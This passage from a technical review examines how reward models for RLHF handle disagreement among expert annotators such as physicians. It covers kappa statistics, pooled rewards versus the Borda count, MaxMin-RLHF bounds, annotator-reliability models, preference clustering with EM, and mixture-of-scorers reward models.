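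Experts who interpret the task differently can also appear to have different tastes. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, give the example of annotators who rank texts by fluency. When two texts are equally fluent, some annotators may choose the shorter one and others the longer. Allowing ties would probably remove some of this disagreement.

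### How much physicians disagree

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreement about priorities in cases where the medical facts do not settle the decision. GPT-5.2 used published cases to draft dilemmas with two defensible recommendations each, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging him. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because clinical evidence or the patient's capacity to decide settled the matter. A separate panel of 25 US physicians then chose one recommendation in each of the remaining 50 cases. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the panel chose the same recommendation. Agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 38% to 82%, and kappa for the whole panel was 0.244.

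This is Fleiss' kappa, a version for any number of raters. It compares A, the average share of rater pairs that agree, with C, the share that would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Kappa depends on the choice of cases as well as on the physicians. When six of eight physicians choose the short answer and two choose the long one, 16 of the 28 pairs of physicians agree (15 on the short answer and one on the long), or 57%. If the developer shows the answers in random order and records whether each physician chose the first or the second, each position gets about half the choices, and C is 0.5. A set of comparisons that all split the panel six to two therefore has a kappa of (0.57 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.14. If the developer adds an equal number of comparisons in which one answer is dangerous and all eight physicians reject it, average agreement rises to 79% and kappa to 0.57,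 even though the physicians' choices in the original comparisons are the same.

Physicians agree much more closely on some other tasks. In Buckley and colleagues' data, weighted kappa between physicians was 0.92 for grading diagnostic reasoning against a rubric and 0.90 for grading management decisions. Because these figures are weighted, they are not strictly comparable with 0.244, but one would expect a large difference. A rubric defines in advance what counts as a good answer, while Chandak and colleagues chose cases in which physicians have to decide this for themselves.

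The 25 physicians could have produced a kappa of 0.244 even if they all had the same priorities but applied them inconsistently. Suppose each picked the favoured recommendation only 75% of the time. Two of them would then agree in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases, and kappa would be 0.25. Chance alone would spread the agreement rates of the 300 possible pairs from roughly 43% to 82%, not much narrower than the observed range. A retest could show how much of the disagreement is inconsistency, but each physician answered each case only once. Chandak and colleagues did ask each of 12 language models every question ten times, and the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases.

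They also estimated how much weight each physician gives to four values from medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Every recommendation has a tag for each value, with +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The log-odds of choosing one recommendation over the other are then

$$\sum_v w_v\,\Delta_v$$

where Δ_v is the difference between the two recommendations' tags for value v, and w_v is the weight to be estimated. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of four features. GPT-5.2 assigned the tags, and physicians reviewed them and changed them in 18 of the 50 cases. For 11 of the 25 physicians, the estimated weights differed significantly from equal weights. However, so did the weights for the pooled panel, which put autonomy well ahead of justice and avoiding harm. If all 25 physicians shared those unequal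 weights, many of them would still fail a test for equal weights, so the result is not evidence that they differ from one another.

Some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the cases. Eight physicians who helped build the benchmark, but were not on the panel of 25, tagged the recommendations again without seeing the original tags. On average, two physicians gave the same tag only 59% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought a value was at stake and the other did not. Members of the panel may have differed in the same way about what each case involved. The estimated weights also depend on the tags. When Chandak and colleagues repeated the analysis with the new tags, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 language models.

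### What a pooled reward model learns from a split panel

Suppose the developer has run all four tests on the eight physicians and found two preference types. Six favour short answers, two favour long ones, and each physician follows their type 90% of the time. The probability that a randomly chosen physician picks the short answer is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

The pooled model therefore learns a reward gap of log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85, in favour of the short answer. A model fitted only to the six physicians who prefer the short answer would learn a gap of 2.2 in its favour, and one fitted only to the other two would learn a gap of the same size in favour of the other answer. The pooled gap is smaller because the physicians disagree, even though their preferences are all equally firm.

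A policy that only maximises the pooled reward gives every patient the short answer. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they sum to one. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the trained policy gives about 4,800 short answers for every long one. With β at 1, it gives the short answer 70% of the time, which matches the panel's choices. But the long answers go to patients at random, so patients of the two physicians who favour the long answer are no more likely to receive it than anyone else.

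With five physicians against three, the pooled gap falls to 0.41, and with four on each side it is zero. Eight indifferent physicians picking at random would also produce a gap of zero. Dumoulin and colleagues observe the same effect in simulation, where strong but opposite preferences show up as probabilities near 0.5. The difference matters to the developer because either answer will do for indifferent physicians, but either answer disappoints half of an evenly split group. The developer can tell the two cases apart by recording who made each choice. Over ten similar comparisons, an indifferent physician picks the short answer about five times, while a physician with a firm preference picks it about nine times or about once.

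### A lower bound on the mismatch

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a minimum distance between the pooled reward and a group's own reward. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. If φ* is the list of weights that fits everyone's choices and φ_u* is the list that fits group u, then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

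Here η_u is the share of the feedback that comes from group u, D is the maximum length of an output's feature vector, and ε measures how far group u stands apart from the others. If j is the group whose choice probabilities differ most from those of group u, then ε is that difference minus the largest difference between group j and any group other than u. With only two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities.

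For the two dissenting physicians, ε is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and η_u is 0.25. If the only feature is +½ for the short answer and −½ for the long one, then D is ½ and the single weight equals the reward gap. The bound is 0.8 × 0.75 / 2 = 0.3. The actual distance is 3.0, because the pooled gap is 0.85 and the dissenters' gap is −2.2. Much of the difference between the bound and the actual distance comes from the constant in the proof. The slope of the logistic function is never more than ¼, and using this fact would replace 4D with D/2 in the denominator and raise the bound to 2.4.

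The proof further assumes that each group's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, that there is unlimited data, and that one group stands apart from the rest, so that ε is positive. It also assumes that the pooled choices fit a Bradley–Terry model. They always do when there are only two outputs, but with three or more, a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models usually isn't exactly a Bradley–Terry model.

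Chakraborty and colleagues then compare a policy trained on the pooled reward with one trained for group u, scoring both by group u's own reward. They derive a lower bound on how much worse the pooled policy does and call this an "impossibility result". The last step of the printed proof fails to square ε(1 − η_u), which makes the stated bound larger than the proof supports. The corrected bound is still positive.

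The result means that if two groups have different weights, more data can't make one set of weights match both. Ten times as many comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the same compromise. The pooled reward can still rank answers correctly for some groups. For the six physicians who prefer short answers, the pooled gap is 0.85 instead of 2.2, but the short answer still comes first. The result also doesn't rule out a single policy that serves both groups acceptably, and Chakraborty and colleagues train such a policy from several rewards. The result applies regardless of why the groups' choices differ, so the bound would be the same if the two dissenters had misread the instructions.

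Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how pooling affects a reward model's accuracy for a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users, one that wanted answers an elementary school child could follow and one that wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. When the groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted their choices correctly 67% and 70% of the time. When one group was twice as large, the model was right 73% of the time for the majority and 49% for the minority. At ten to one, the figures were 72% and 42%. Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority had already occurred at two to one, and the panel of eight is more uneven than that. However, real physicians probably differ less sharply than these simulated users.

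In another of their experiments, the majority, who gave 80% of the feedback, wanted positive film reviews of any length, and the minority wanted short reviews of any sentiment. The policy trained on a pooled reward wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, even though short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups.

### Lukewarm coffee and the Borda count

With two possible answers, a pooled model can only favour one side or come out neutral, but with a range of answers it can favour a compromise that nobody wants. Dumoulin and colleagues show this by simulating two people, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. For each comparison, the simulation picks one of them at random, offers two cups at different temperatures and records the choice but not who made it. A model trained on these choices as if they came from one person learns to serve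 lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes. Lukewarm coffee does well because each person prefers it to the other's favourite.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They simulated one annotator who liked sentences of up to 20 tokens and another who liked sentences of 30 to 50. A model trained on their mixed choices often wrote sentences of medium length. When the choices came from a single simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, the model learned to write both. In the coffee example, they separated the two people's preferences without knowing who had made which choice, but the same approach failed with the sentences. For the blood-pressure question, the equivalent of lukewarm coffee might be an answer that mentions diet and exercise, making it too long for the six physicians, but without the figures a patient would need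 to choose, leaving it with too little detail for the two.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is judging. They prove that standard preference learning combines choices across hidden contexts according to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it.

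The connection follows from the way developers fit the reward. If p_ij is the share of choices that favour output i over output j, and every pair appears equally often, the loss is lowest when, for each output i,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is the average number of other outputs that i beats, which is its Borda count divided by the number of voters. An output with a higher reward has a higher total on the left, so the fitted rewards put the outputs in the same order as their Borda counts.

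This order can go against the majority. Suppose the developer adds three weaker versions of the long answer to the comparisons. The six physicians rank the short answer first, the original long answer second and the weaker versions below it. The two dissenters rank the original long answer first, then the weaker versions, and put the short answer last. If everyone chooses according to these rankings, the short answer gets four points from each of the six and none from the two, or 24 in total. The original long answer gets three points from each of the six and four from each of the two, or 26 in total. It therefore receives the highest reward, although six of the eight physicians prefer the short answer.

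A pooled reward can therefore depend on which outputs the developer included. If the developer left out the weaker long answers, the short answer would win again. The usual claim that pooling favours the majority holds for two outputs, but not always for more.

The Borda count also takes little account of how strongly people feel. One physician may think the short answer slightly worse than the long one, and another may think it negligent. If both reject it nearly every time, their choices look the same. To account for the strength of these objections, a developer would need scores or written reasons as well as comparisons.

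### Models that treat disagreement as unreliability

If the developer knows who made each choice, the reward model can give some experts more influence than others. The usual way is to assume that there is one correct reward and to learn how reliably each expert follows it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a parameter α_k for each expert k to the Bradley–Terry model:

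$$P(\text{expert } k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r(A) - r(B))\big)$$

An expert with a large positive α_k usually chooses the output with the higher reward. An expert with an α_k near zero chooses more or less at random, so their choices have little effect on the reward. An expert with a negative α_k tends to choose the output with the lower reward, so each of their choices counts as evidence for the output they rejected.

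Training adjusts the reward and each expert's parameter α_k together. At the start, every expert has the same influence and all rewards are equal, so the first step moves the reward towards whatever most choices favour. After that, α_k rises for experts who agree with the emerging reward and falls for those who don't. In 200 simulations with three reliable experts and one who reversed the correct order, α_k settled at about +0.84 for the reliable experts and −0.84 for the other, and the method always found the correct reward. With one reliable expert and three who reversed the order, it always found the reversed reward. With ten experts, it was almost always right when reliable experts outnumbered those who reversed the order, but near chance when their numbers were equal.

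The comparisons alone cannot settle which side is right, because reversing the sign of every reward and every α_k leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, once the scale of α_k is fixed, the comparisons determine both the rewards and the reliabilities, except for this choice of sign and a constant added to all rewards. The proof requires chains of shared comparisons that link all the experts, which is a reason to have a panel of physicians judge some of the same answers.

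The model would treat the two dissenters among the eight physicians as supporters of the short answer. Suppose all the training comparisons are between a short answer and a long one. With α_k at +1 for the six and −1 for the two, a reward gap of 2.2 in favour of the short answer predicts the physicians' choices exactly: the six pick it 90% of the time and the two pick it 10% of the time. If each physician has supplied 100 comparisons, the 200 from the dissenters count as evidence for the short answer. In the pooled model, those comparisons at least reduced the gap to 0.85.

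Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use a reliability parameter that can't go below zero. Their method is for classification, where each item has one correct label out of K. It models an annotator's label as a mixture of the language model's prediction and a random guess:

$$P(\text{label } y) = \beta_i\,P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

Here β_i is annotator i's reliability, between 0 and 1, and is unrelated to the penalty β. K is 2 for a choice between two answers. If the model favours the short answer, it fits the two dissenters best by setting their β_i to zero, which treats their choices as coin tosses and so ignores them instead of reversing them.

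Both methods work well for the problem they were designed to solve. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested theirs on data with reference labels, such as Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had marked as personal attacks or not. Individual workers matched the reference labels from 9% to 100% of the time. On three such datasets, the method beat every alternative tested, the strongest by 2.9 percentage points on average. The margin would probably be smaller with ordinary annotators, because the researchers trained only on labels from the most and least accurate workers. Hosseini and colleagues tested theirs on simulated robots with simulated experts. On one manipulation task where one expert in four reversed the order, it succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as the next best method.

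These tests have a correct answer that the unreliable annotators get wrong. Discounting dissenting physicians is right when they are also mistaken, for example if the two prefer the long answer because of an outdated belief about the tablets. It is wrong when they understand the facts as well as the other six but have different priorities. The fitted parameters don't show which is the case, because a consistent error and a consistent difference in priorities produce the same choices.

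The model can do harm even on questions where nobody disagrees. Suppose half the comparisons are between short and long answers, and in the other half one answer is dangerous. The two dissenters agree with the others 90% of the time about dangerous answers but only 10% of the time about length. If the reward gaps are equally large in both kinds of comparison, the best single α_k for each dissenter is zero. Their choices about dangerous answers then have no effect on the model, although they are as good at spotting them as anyone else. In Hosseini and colleagues' simulations, α_k similarly ended up near zero or slightly positive when the fourth expert reversed the order only some of the time. They note that a single parameter per expert can't represent someone who is reliable on some questions and not on others.

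A developer can check for this by including comparisons that have a settled answer. If a physician gets 95% of these right but sides with the minority in 90% of the contested comparisons, incompetence and carelessness probably don't explain the disagreement. Settled comparisons could also help fix the sign of the reward, for which Hosseini and colleagues suggest using an external anchor. But settled comparisons can't show which side is right about length, where there may be no correct answer. If several physicians pass the check and still have strongly negative parameters on the same contested comparisons, the developer should consider fitting a separate reward for them.

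## Grouping experts by what they prefer

A developer who has recorded which physician made each comparison can look for physicians who judge alike and fit one reward model to each group. This is difficult because the developer starts with neither the groups nor the reward models, and each depends on the other. Fitting the models would be routine if the groups were known, and given fitted models, the developer could easily see which one best predicted each physician's choices.

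Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write the two unknowns into one objective. For a chosen number of clusters K, they look for the reward models r_1 to r_K that maximise

$$\sum_i \; \max_{k} \; \sum_j \log P_{r_k}(o_{ij})$$

Here o_ij is the j-th choice by expert i, and P_{r_k} is the probability of that choice under reward model k. The inner sum measures how well reward model k fits all of expert i's choices. The maximum selects the best score for each expert, and the outer sum adds these scores across experts. All of an expert's choices count towards the same cluster, so a physician can't belong to one cluster for questions about blood pressure and another for questions about diabetes.

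Suppose each of the eight physicians has made ten choices between a short answer and a long one. Six of them picked the short answer nine times, and the other two picked it once. The best single reward model gives the short answer a probability of 70%, which makes the objective −48.9. With one reward model for the six physicians (90%) and another for the other two (10%), the objective rises to −26.0. Values closer to zero mean the recorded choices are more probable under the models.

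### Assign, refit, repeat

Eight physicians can form two clusters in only 127 ways, but 60 people can do so in more than 10^17 ways. The usual method therefore alternates between the two unknowns instead of trying every division:

1. Start K reward models that differ from one another.
2. Assign each expert to the reward model that makes that expert's choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of its members.
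4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes cluster.

Clustering can still work when the starting models are poor. Suppose the first model gives the short answer a probability of 60% and the second gives it 50%. If a physician picked the short answer nine times out of ten, her ten choices have a probability of 0.0040 under the first model and 0.0010 under the second, so she joins the first cluster. If another physician picked it only once, the probabilities are 0.00016 and 0.0010, so he joins the second. Refitting changes the models' probabilities for the short answer to 90% and 10%, and nobody changes cluster after that.

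For practical use, Park and colleagues replace the reward models with policies that they train directly on the comparisons. They pick K people at random and train one policy on each person's choices. In every round, they reassign K randomly chosen people and train for a few steps on those people's comparisons. At the end, they assign everyone once more. Chakraborty and colleagues start from pretrained reward models and reassign everyone in every round.

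### Partial membership

Assigning each expert to exactly one cluster discards information about how clear the assignment was. Expectation maximisation (EM) keeps this information by giving each expert a degree of membership in every cluster. Suppose an expert has made four choices. If she belonged to the first preference type, these choices would have had probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, and if she belonged to the second, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.3024 for the first type and 0.012 for the second. If both types are equally common, the probability that she belongs to the first is

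$$\frac{0.3024}{0.3024 + 0.012} = 0.96$$

In general, with π_k for the share of experts in cluster k, expert i's membership in that cluster is

$$w_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j P_{r_k}(o_{ij})}{\sum_l \pi_l \prod_j P_{r_l}(o_{ij})}$$

If only a quarter of the panel belonged to the first type, the same four choices would give her a membership of 0.89. When the developer refits the reward models, they weight her comparisons by w_ik in the loss for cluster k. With equal shares, her weights are 0.96 in the first cluster and 0.04 in the second. The developer then sets each π_k to the average membership in cluster k and repeats the process.

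The two versions differ most when an expert's choices are ambiguous. Another expert's four choices might have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 under the first type and 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 under the second. Her membership in the first cluster is 0.54, but hard assignment counts all her comparisons towards that cluster. More choices usually remove the ambiguity. The first expert's four choices favour the first type by 25 to 1, and another four like them would raise the ratio to 635 to 1. The weighted version should therefore help most when each expert has given only a few labels.

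These memberships are only as reliable as the reward models used to calculate them. In a cluster of two physicians, each physician supplies half the comparisons used to train the reward model, so the model will tend to fit her choices well whether or not she belongs there. A developer could reduce this effect by training the model without her comparisons when calculating her membership.

Park and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues both refer to EM, but they assign each person to a single cluster. Kim and colleagues do the same in their robotics method, PREC (Preference-based REward Clustering). None of them uses the weighted version, so their experiments don't show how much it would help a panel with few labels.

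### Why the starting point matters

In the hard version, neither assigning nor refitting can lower the objective, and a panel can be divided in only finitely many ways, so the alternation always stops. But it may not stop at the best division.

In a different hypothetical panel of eight physicians, four prefer short answers and four prefer long ones. Within each group, two prefer plain language and two prefer clinical terms. Each physician judges ten pairs that differ only in length, following their preference nine times, and ten pairs that differ only in language, following it eight times. With two clusters, dividing the panel by length gives an objective of −81.5, and dividing it by language gives −95.5.

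If the alternation starts from the division by language, it stays there. Each cluster contains equal numbers of physicians who prefer short and long answers, so length doesn't affect either reward model's scores. Every physician then stays with the model that matches their language preference. If the developer starts from two randomly chosen physicians, as Park and colleagues do, eight of the 28 possible pairs differ only in language, and those pairs lead to the worse division.

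The usual remedy is to run the method from many starting points and keep the result with the highest objective. For eight physicians and two clusters, a developer can avoid the problem by trying all 127 divisions, which takes little compute if the features stay fixed and only their weights need refitting. A division with a lower objective can still reflect a real disagreement. These physicians disagree about language as well as length, and two clusters can represent only one of those disagreements.

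### Features learned from the whole panel

A language model describes each output with thousands of numerical features. If a physician has made 100 comparisons, thousands of different sets of weights will predict all of them correctly, and most of those sets will predict her next choice badly. A shared representation reduces the number of weights to learn. Park and colleagues write expert i's reward as

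$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \psi\big(\phi(x,y)\big)$$

where φ gives the d features from a pretrained language model, ψ compresses them into a much smaller number m, and θ_i is the list of expert i's weights on those m features. Everyone's comparisons help to determine ψ, and only θ_i has to come from the expert's own. With clusters, the members of each cluster share one list of weights.

Sharing features saves parameters only when there are clearly more experts than shared features, and the saving grows with the size of the panel. When ψ is linear, it has dm parameters and the N experts add another Nm, while separate rewards would need Nd. With d = 4,096, eight experts need 32,768 parameters for separate rewards, 8,208 with two shared features, and 32,832 with eight shared features. A hundred experts with eight shared features need 33,568 parameters instead of 409,600.

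A developer with a small panel would therefore probably do better to learn ψ from a larger group and use the physicians' comparisons only for the weights, as in the earlier work on reward features. Park and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. But the larger group may not care about the same things. If ordinary users don't care whether an answer states the uncertainty of its figures, the compressed features may leave this out, and no weights could then represent the preferences of the two physicians who value it.

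Park and colleagues exclude this problem in their main results by assuming that people's true weights are spread evenly over all m directions. This is a strong requirement for a panel with two preference types. If everyone of a type has identical weights, the panel's weights point in at most two directions, so the assumption fails whenever there are more than two shared features.

Under their assumptions, they bound how far a policy trained on the estimated reward falls short of a comparison policy, measured by the person's true reward. One part of the bound comes from learning the shared features and shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. Another part comes from learning the person's weights, and it grows with m and shrinks only as that person makes more comparisons. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce the shortfall faster than √(m/n), where n is the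 number of comparisons per person. To halve the worst-case shortfall, a physician would need to make four times as many comparisons, however many colleagues had contributed to the features.

### More clusters, fewer comparisons in each

Adding clusters makes preferences within each one more uniform but leaves fewer comparisons for training each reward model. Park and colleagues prove a bound for their clustering method that reflects this trade-off. The bias term depends on how differently each person chooses from their cluster as a whole, and it falls as the number of clusters rises. The variance term comes from estimating the clusters' rewards with limited data, and it grows as clusters are added.

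The theorem doesn't help much in deciding how many clusters a panel can support, so that has to be checked separately. The variance part of its bound falls only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per person. Halving it would therefore take about 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for individual weights. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to their analysis, which has to hold for every possible assignment of people to clusters. The largest variance terms also don't shrink when more people join the panel. In practice, though, a cluster with more members should have a better reward model, because refitting uses all its members' comparisons.

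### Tests with simulated groups

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether the alternation can find known groups. GPT-4 simulated 40 users in each group by following written preferences. The researchers mixed 30 users from each of two groups, hid which group each user belonged to, and fitted two reward models using the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2. After the fourth round, all 60 users were in the right cluster. The result was similar on three datasets with different pairs of preferences.

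This shows that the method works under favourable conditions. The groups were equal in size, the researchers set K to the true number of groups, and the simulated users in each group all followed the same instruction. Sharp differences between groups make experts easier to assign. Suppose both reward models are already correct and each expert has chosen between a short answer and a long one five times. If one type of expert picks the short answer 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time, fewer than 1% of experts end up in the wrong cluster. With rates of 60% and 40%, the error rises to 32%, and it is still 15% after 25 choices.

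Kim and colleagues also report that PREC grouped users more accurately than the alternatives in simulated locomotion tasks, even though different users had labelled different recordings of the robots' movements. Measuring this accuracy requires knowing the true groups, which is hardly possible outside a constructed test. The setting is still relevant to expert panels because a cardiologist and a psychiatrist may never judge the same answer. PREC can compare users who share no recordings because it describes every recording with the same features. It learns these features without labels, so careless labels can't distort them. When labels were sparse and noisy, PREC's policies did better than an existing single-policy method on all three of the paper's measures of social welfare. They also beat policies trained separately for each user.

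Unequal group sizes make the problem harder. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) varied the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20% and compared two methods. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, fits a separate reward model to each group, while their own method gives each group separate weights on shared features. Both methods then train one policy for whichever group is worst off. The researchers gave both methods the group labels, so the experiments test how well each method learns a minority's reward, not how well it recovers the groups.

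All the judgments in these experiments were simulated. In the first task, the policy wrote film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the second task, the policy solved school mathematics problems. Both groups gave 20% of the weight to correct answers, but the majority gave the rest to brevity and the minority gave it to detailed, Socratic explanations. The table shows the policy's average score by the minority's standard. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

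| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On reviews, sharing features helped at every minority share, and most at 1%. On mathematics, it helped up to 10%, but separate models did better at 15% and 20%. A lack of minority data could explain why separate models caught up only at larger shares, but not why they scored much lower at 5% than at 1%. The reported margins of error on mathematics are at most 0.004, so they probably reflect variation between test answers and not between training runs. Another training run might change the share at which separate models overtake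 shared features.

It is also unclear why sharing features helped. Mukherjee and colleagues used two groups in both experiments, with two shared features for reviews and 16 for mathematics. In the linear model they analyse, each group could put all its weight on its own feature, which would amount to two separate reward models, so sharing features doesn't restrict the rewards. Training the groups together may still steer the features towards what the groups have in common, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

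Their theory doesn't settle the question. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error in every group's reward shrinks with the total number of comparisons from all groups. This can't be true in general, because it implies that a group that supplied no comparisons would also get an accurate reward, even though the data would contain no information about its weights. The bound by Park and colleagues avoids this problem because it includes a term that shrinks only with the person's own comparisons.

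### Tests with real annotators

The evidence from real people comes from crowd workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts. Park and colleagues took the five workers with the most comparisons and used 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 for validation. They fitted a pooled reward model, one with individual weights for each worker and one with two clusters, using GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). With Llama 3, both the individual and the clustered models predicted the workers' choices significantly better than the pooled model (p < 0.006). Both did well only when the upper 30% of the language model's layers were adapted too. Individual weights on entirely frozen features did worse.

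These results show that real annotators can differ enough for a pooled reward to lose accuracy. But clustering is meant for people who have supplied few labels, and each of these workers had supplied more than 50 times as many as a physician with 100 comparisons. Five people are also too few to show that preference types exist, because if they are split into two clusters, the smaller one has at most two members.

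*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, published in January 2026, used more workers from the same dataset. It trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model together with an embedding for each of 21 workers. Each embedding is a short list of numbers meant to summarise one worker's preferences. The paper then split the workers into two groups by their embeddings and fitted a reward model to each group. The pooled model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% and 52.7% for the two group models. The paper presents this as an improvement from clustering and describes the work as preliminary.

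All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper gives no margins of error. It also doesn't report the pooled model's accuracy for each group separately. One group's choices may have been easier to predict, in which case the pooled model might have done equally well on them.

The embeddings show little sign of groups. With embeddings of eight numbers, the highest similarity the paper lists between any two workers is 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 21 random lists of eight numbers, about one of the 210 pairs would exceed 0.80. With 16 numbers, the length used for the grouping, the highest listed similarity is 0.45, and about seven random pairs would exceed that. The two groups may therefore have little to do with what the workers preferred.

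None of these experiments involved professional judgement. They show that the alternating procedure can recover simulated groups with sharply different preferences, and that modelling differences between real annotators can improve predictions when each annotator has supplied thousands of comparisons. No one has tested whether the procedure can find preference types among a few physicians with a hundred comparisons each.

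### Clusters or individual weights

A developer can also model each expert individually instead of clustering them. Park and colleagues' first algorithm gives each person their own weights on the shared features. Mukherjee and colleagues also mention PAL and variational preference learning, both from 2024, among the methods that adapt a model to individual users.

Individual weights make most sense when experts differ by degree or on several matters at once. If physicians' preferences for short answers range evenly from strong to weak, any boundary between two clusters will separate some physicians who hardly differ and group others who differ a lot. If physicians are split two ways on length, on language and on how much to say about risks, there are eight possible combinations, and a panel of eight might have one physician in each. Pooling labels from any two of them would ignore at least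 one disagreement, but three weights per physician could describe all eight. Individual weights also let a new physician join without having to fit into an existing group.

The case for clustering is strongest when each expert has few labels and the members of a group are similar but not identical. Suppose a physician would pick the short answer 85% of the time, while the average for her cluster of six is 90%. If each of the six has made ten choices, the cluster's estimate is typically off from her true rate by 6 percentage points, and an estimate from her own choices is off by 11. With 100 choices each, the errors are 5 and 4 points, so her own estimate is better. The two are equally accurate at about 45 choices per physician. That break-even point would be higher if the model had to learn many weights from each physician's choices instead of a single rate. The results for PREC also support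 clustering when labels are sparse.

Clustering leaves fewer policies to validate, and it lets a developer ask the members of each cluster whether they recognise the preference it is supposed to represent. If each physician has a separate list of weights instead, no one else can confirm that an unusual preference is more than noise.

The two approaches can work together. Park and colleagues first learn the shared features with a separate list of weights for each person, then fit the clusters. A developer could examine the individual weights before fitting the clusters. If the weights form two tight bunches, using two clusters loses very little information. If they are spread evenly, clustering may still be a useful way to pool scarce labels, but the developer shouldn't describe the clusters as types of physician.

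## Finding preference types in comparisons and written reasons

Grouping physicians requires a record of who made each choice. Many datasets lack one, and even a complete record may not help if a physician applies different standards to different cases. The same physician might want a short answer for a man with slightly raised blood pressure and a full list of options for a woman choosing a cancer treatment. When records are missing or standards vary by case, a developer can try to group the judgements instead of the physicians.

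### Several scorers and a router

One approach is to build several scorers into a single reward model. Another part of the network, the router, decides how much each scorer counts for a given input. The technical name is a "mixture of experts", but an "expert" in this sense is a part of a neural network, not a physician or any other person. The word "scorer" avoids the confusion. If r_k is the k-th scorer and π_k(x) is the weight the router gives it on prompt x, the reward is

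$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

The weights add up to one. If two scorers give the short answer scores of 3 and −1, and the router weights them 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is 2.2. Training adjusts the scorers and the router together, without any labels for which scorer should handle which prompts.

Without extra terms in its loss, such a model may not divide the work among its scorers at all. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained five scorers on 36,000 comparisons from Reddit forums and found that the router gave all five nearly equal weight on every prompt. They then added three terms to the loss. The sparsity term rewards the router for concentrating each prompt's weight on few scorers, the balance term rewards it for using all the scorers over a batch of prompts, and the diversity term penalises scorers whose reward gaps rise and fall together.

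Of the 50 prompts on which each scorer received the most weight, 84.8% came from the scorer's main subject category (academic, professional, cooking or fiction) with the added terms, compared with 60.8% without them. Training did not use the category labels. Each scorer was also 5.6 percentage points more accurate on its own category than the average scorer. However, overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, slightly below the 70.7% of an ordinary reward model with one scorer.

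Without the balance term, the router could achieve perfect sparsity by sending every prompt to the same scorer, and the other scorers would learn nothing useful. The table shows some of the settings that Wang and colleagues tried, each trained once with the same diversity term. Spread ranges from 0, when one scorer gets all the weight, to 1, when all five get equal weight.

| Sparsity | Balance | Spread per prompt | Spread over all prompts | Top prompts in main category | Accuracy advantage in own category |
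|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49% | −0.1 points |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 44% | −0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 86% | 5.8 points |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 92% | 1.4 points |

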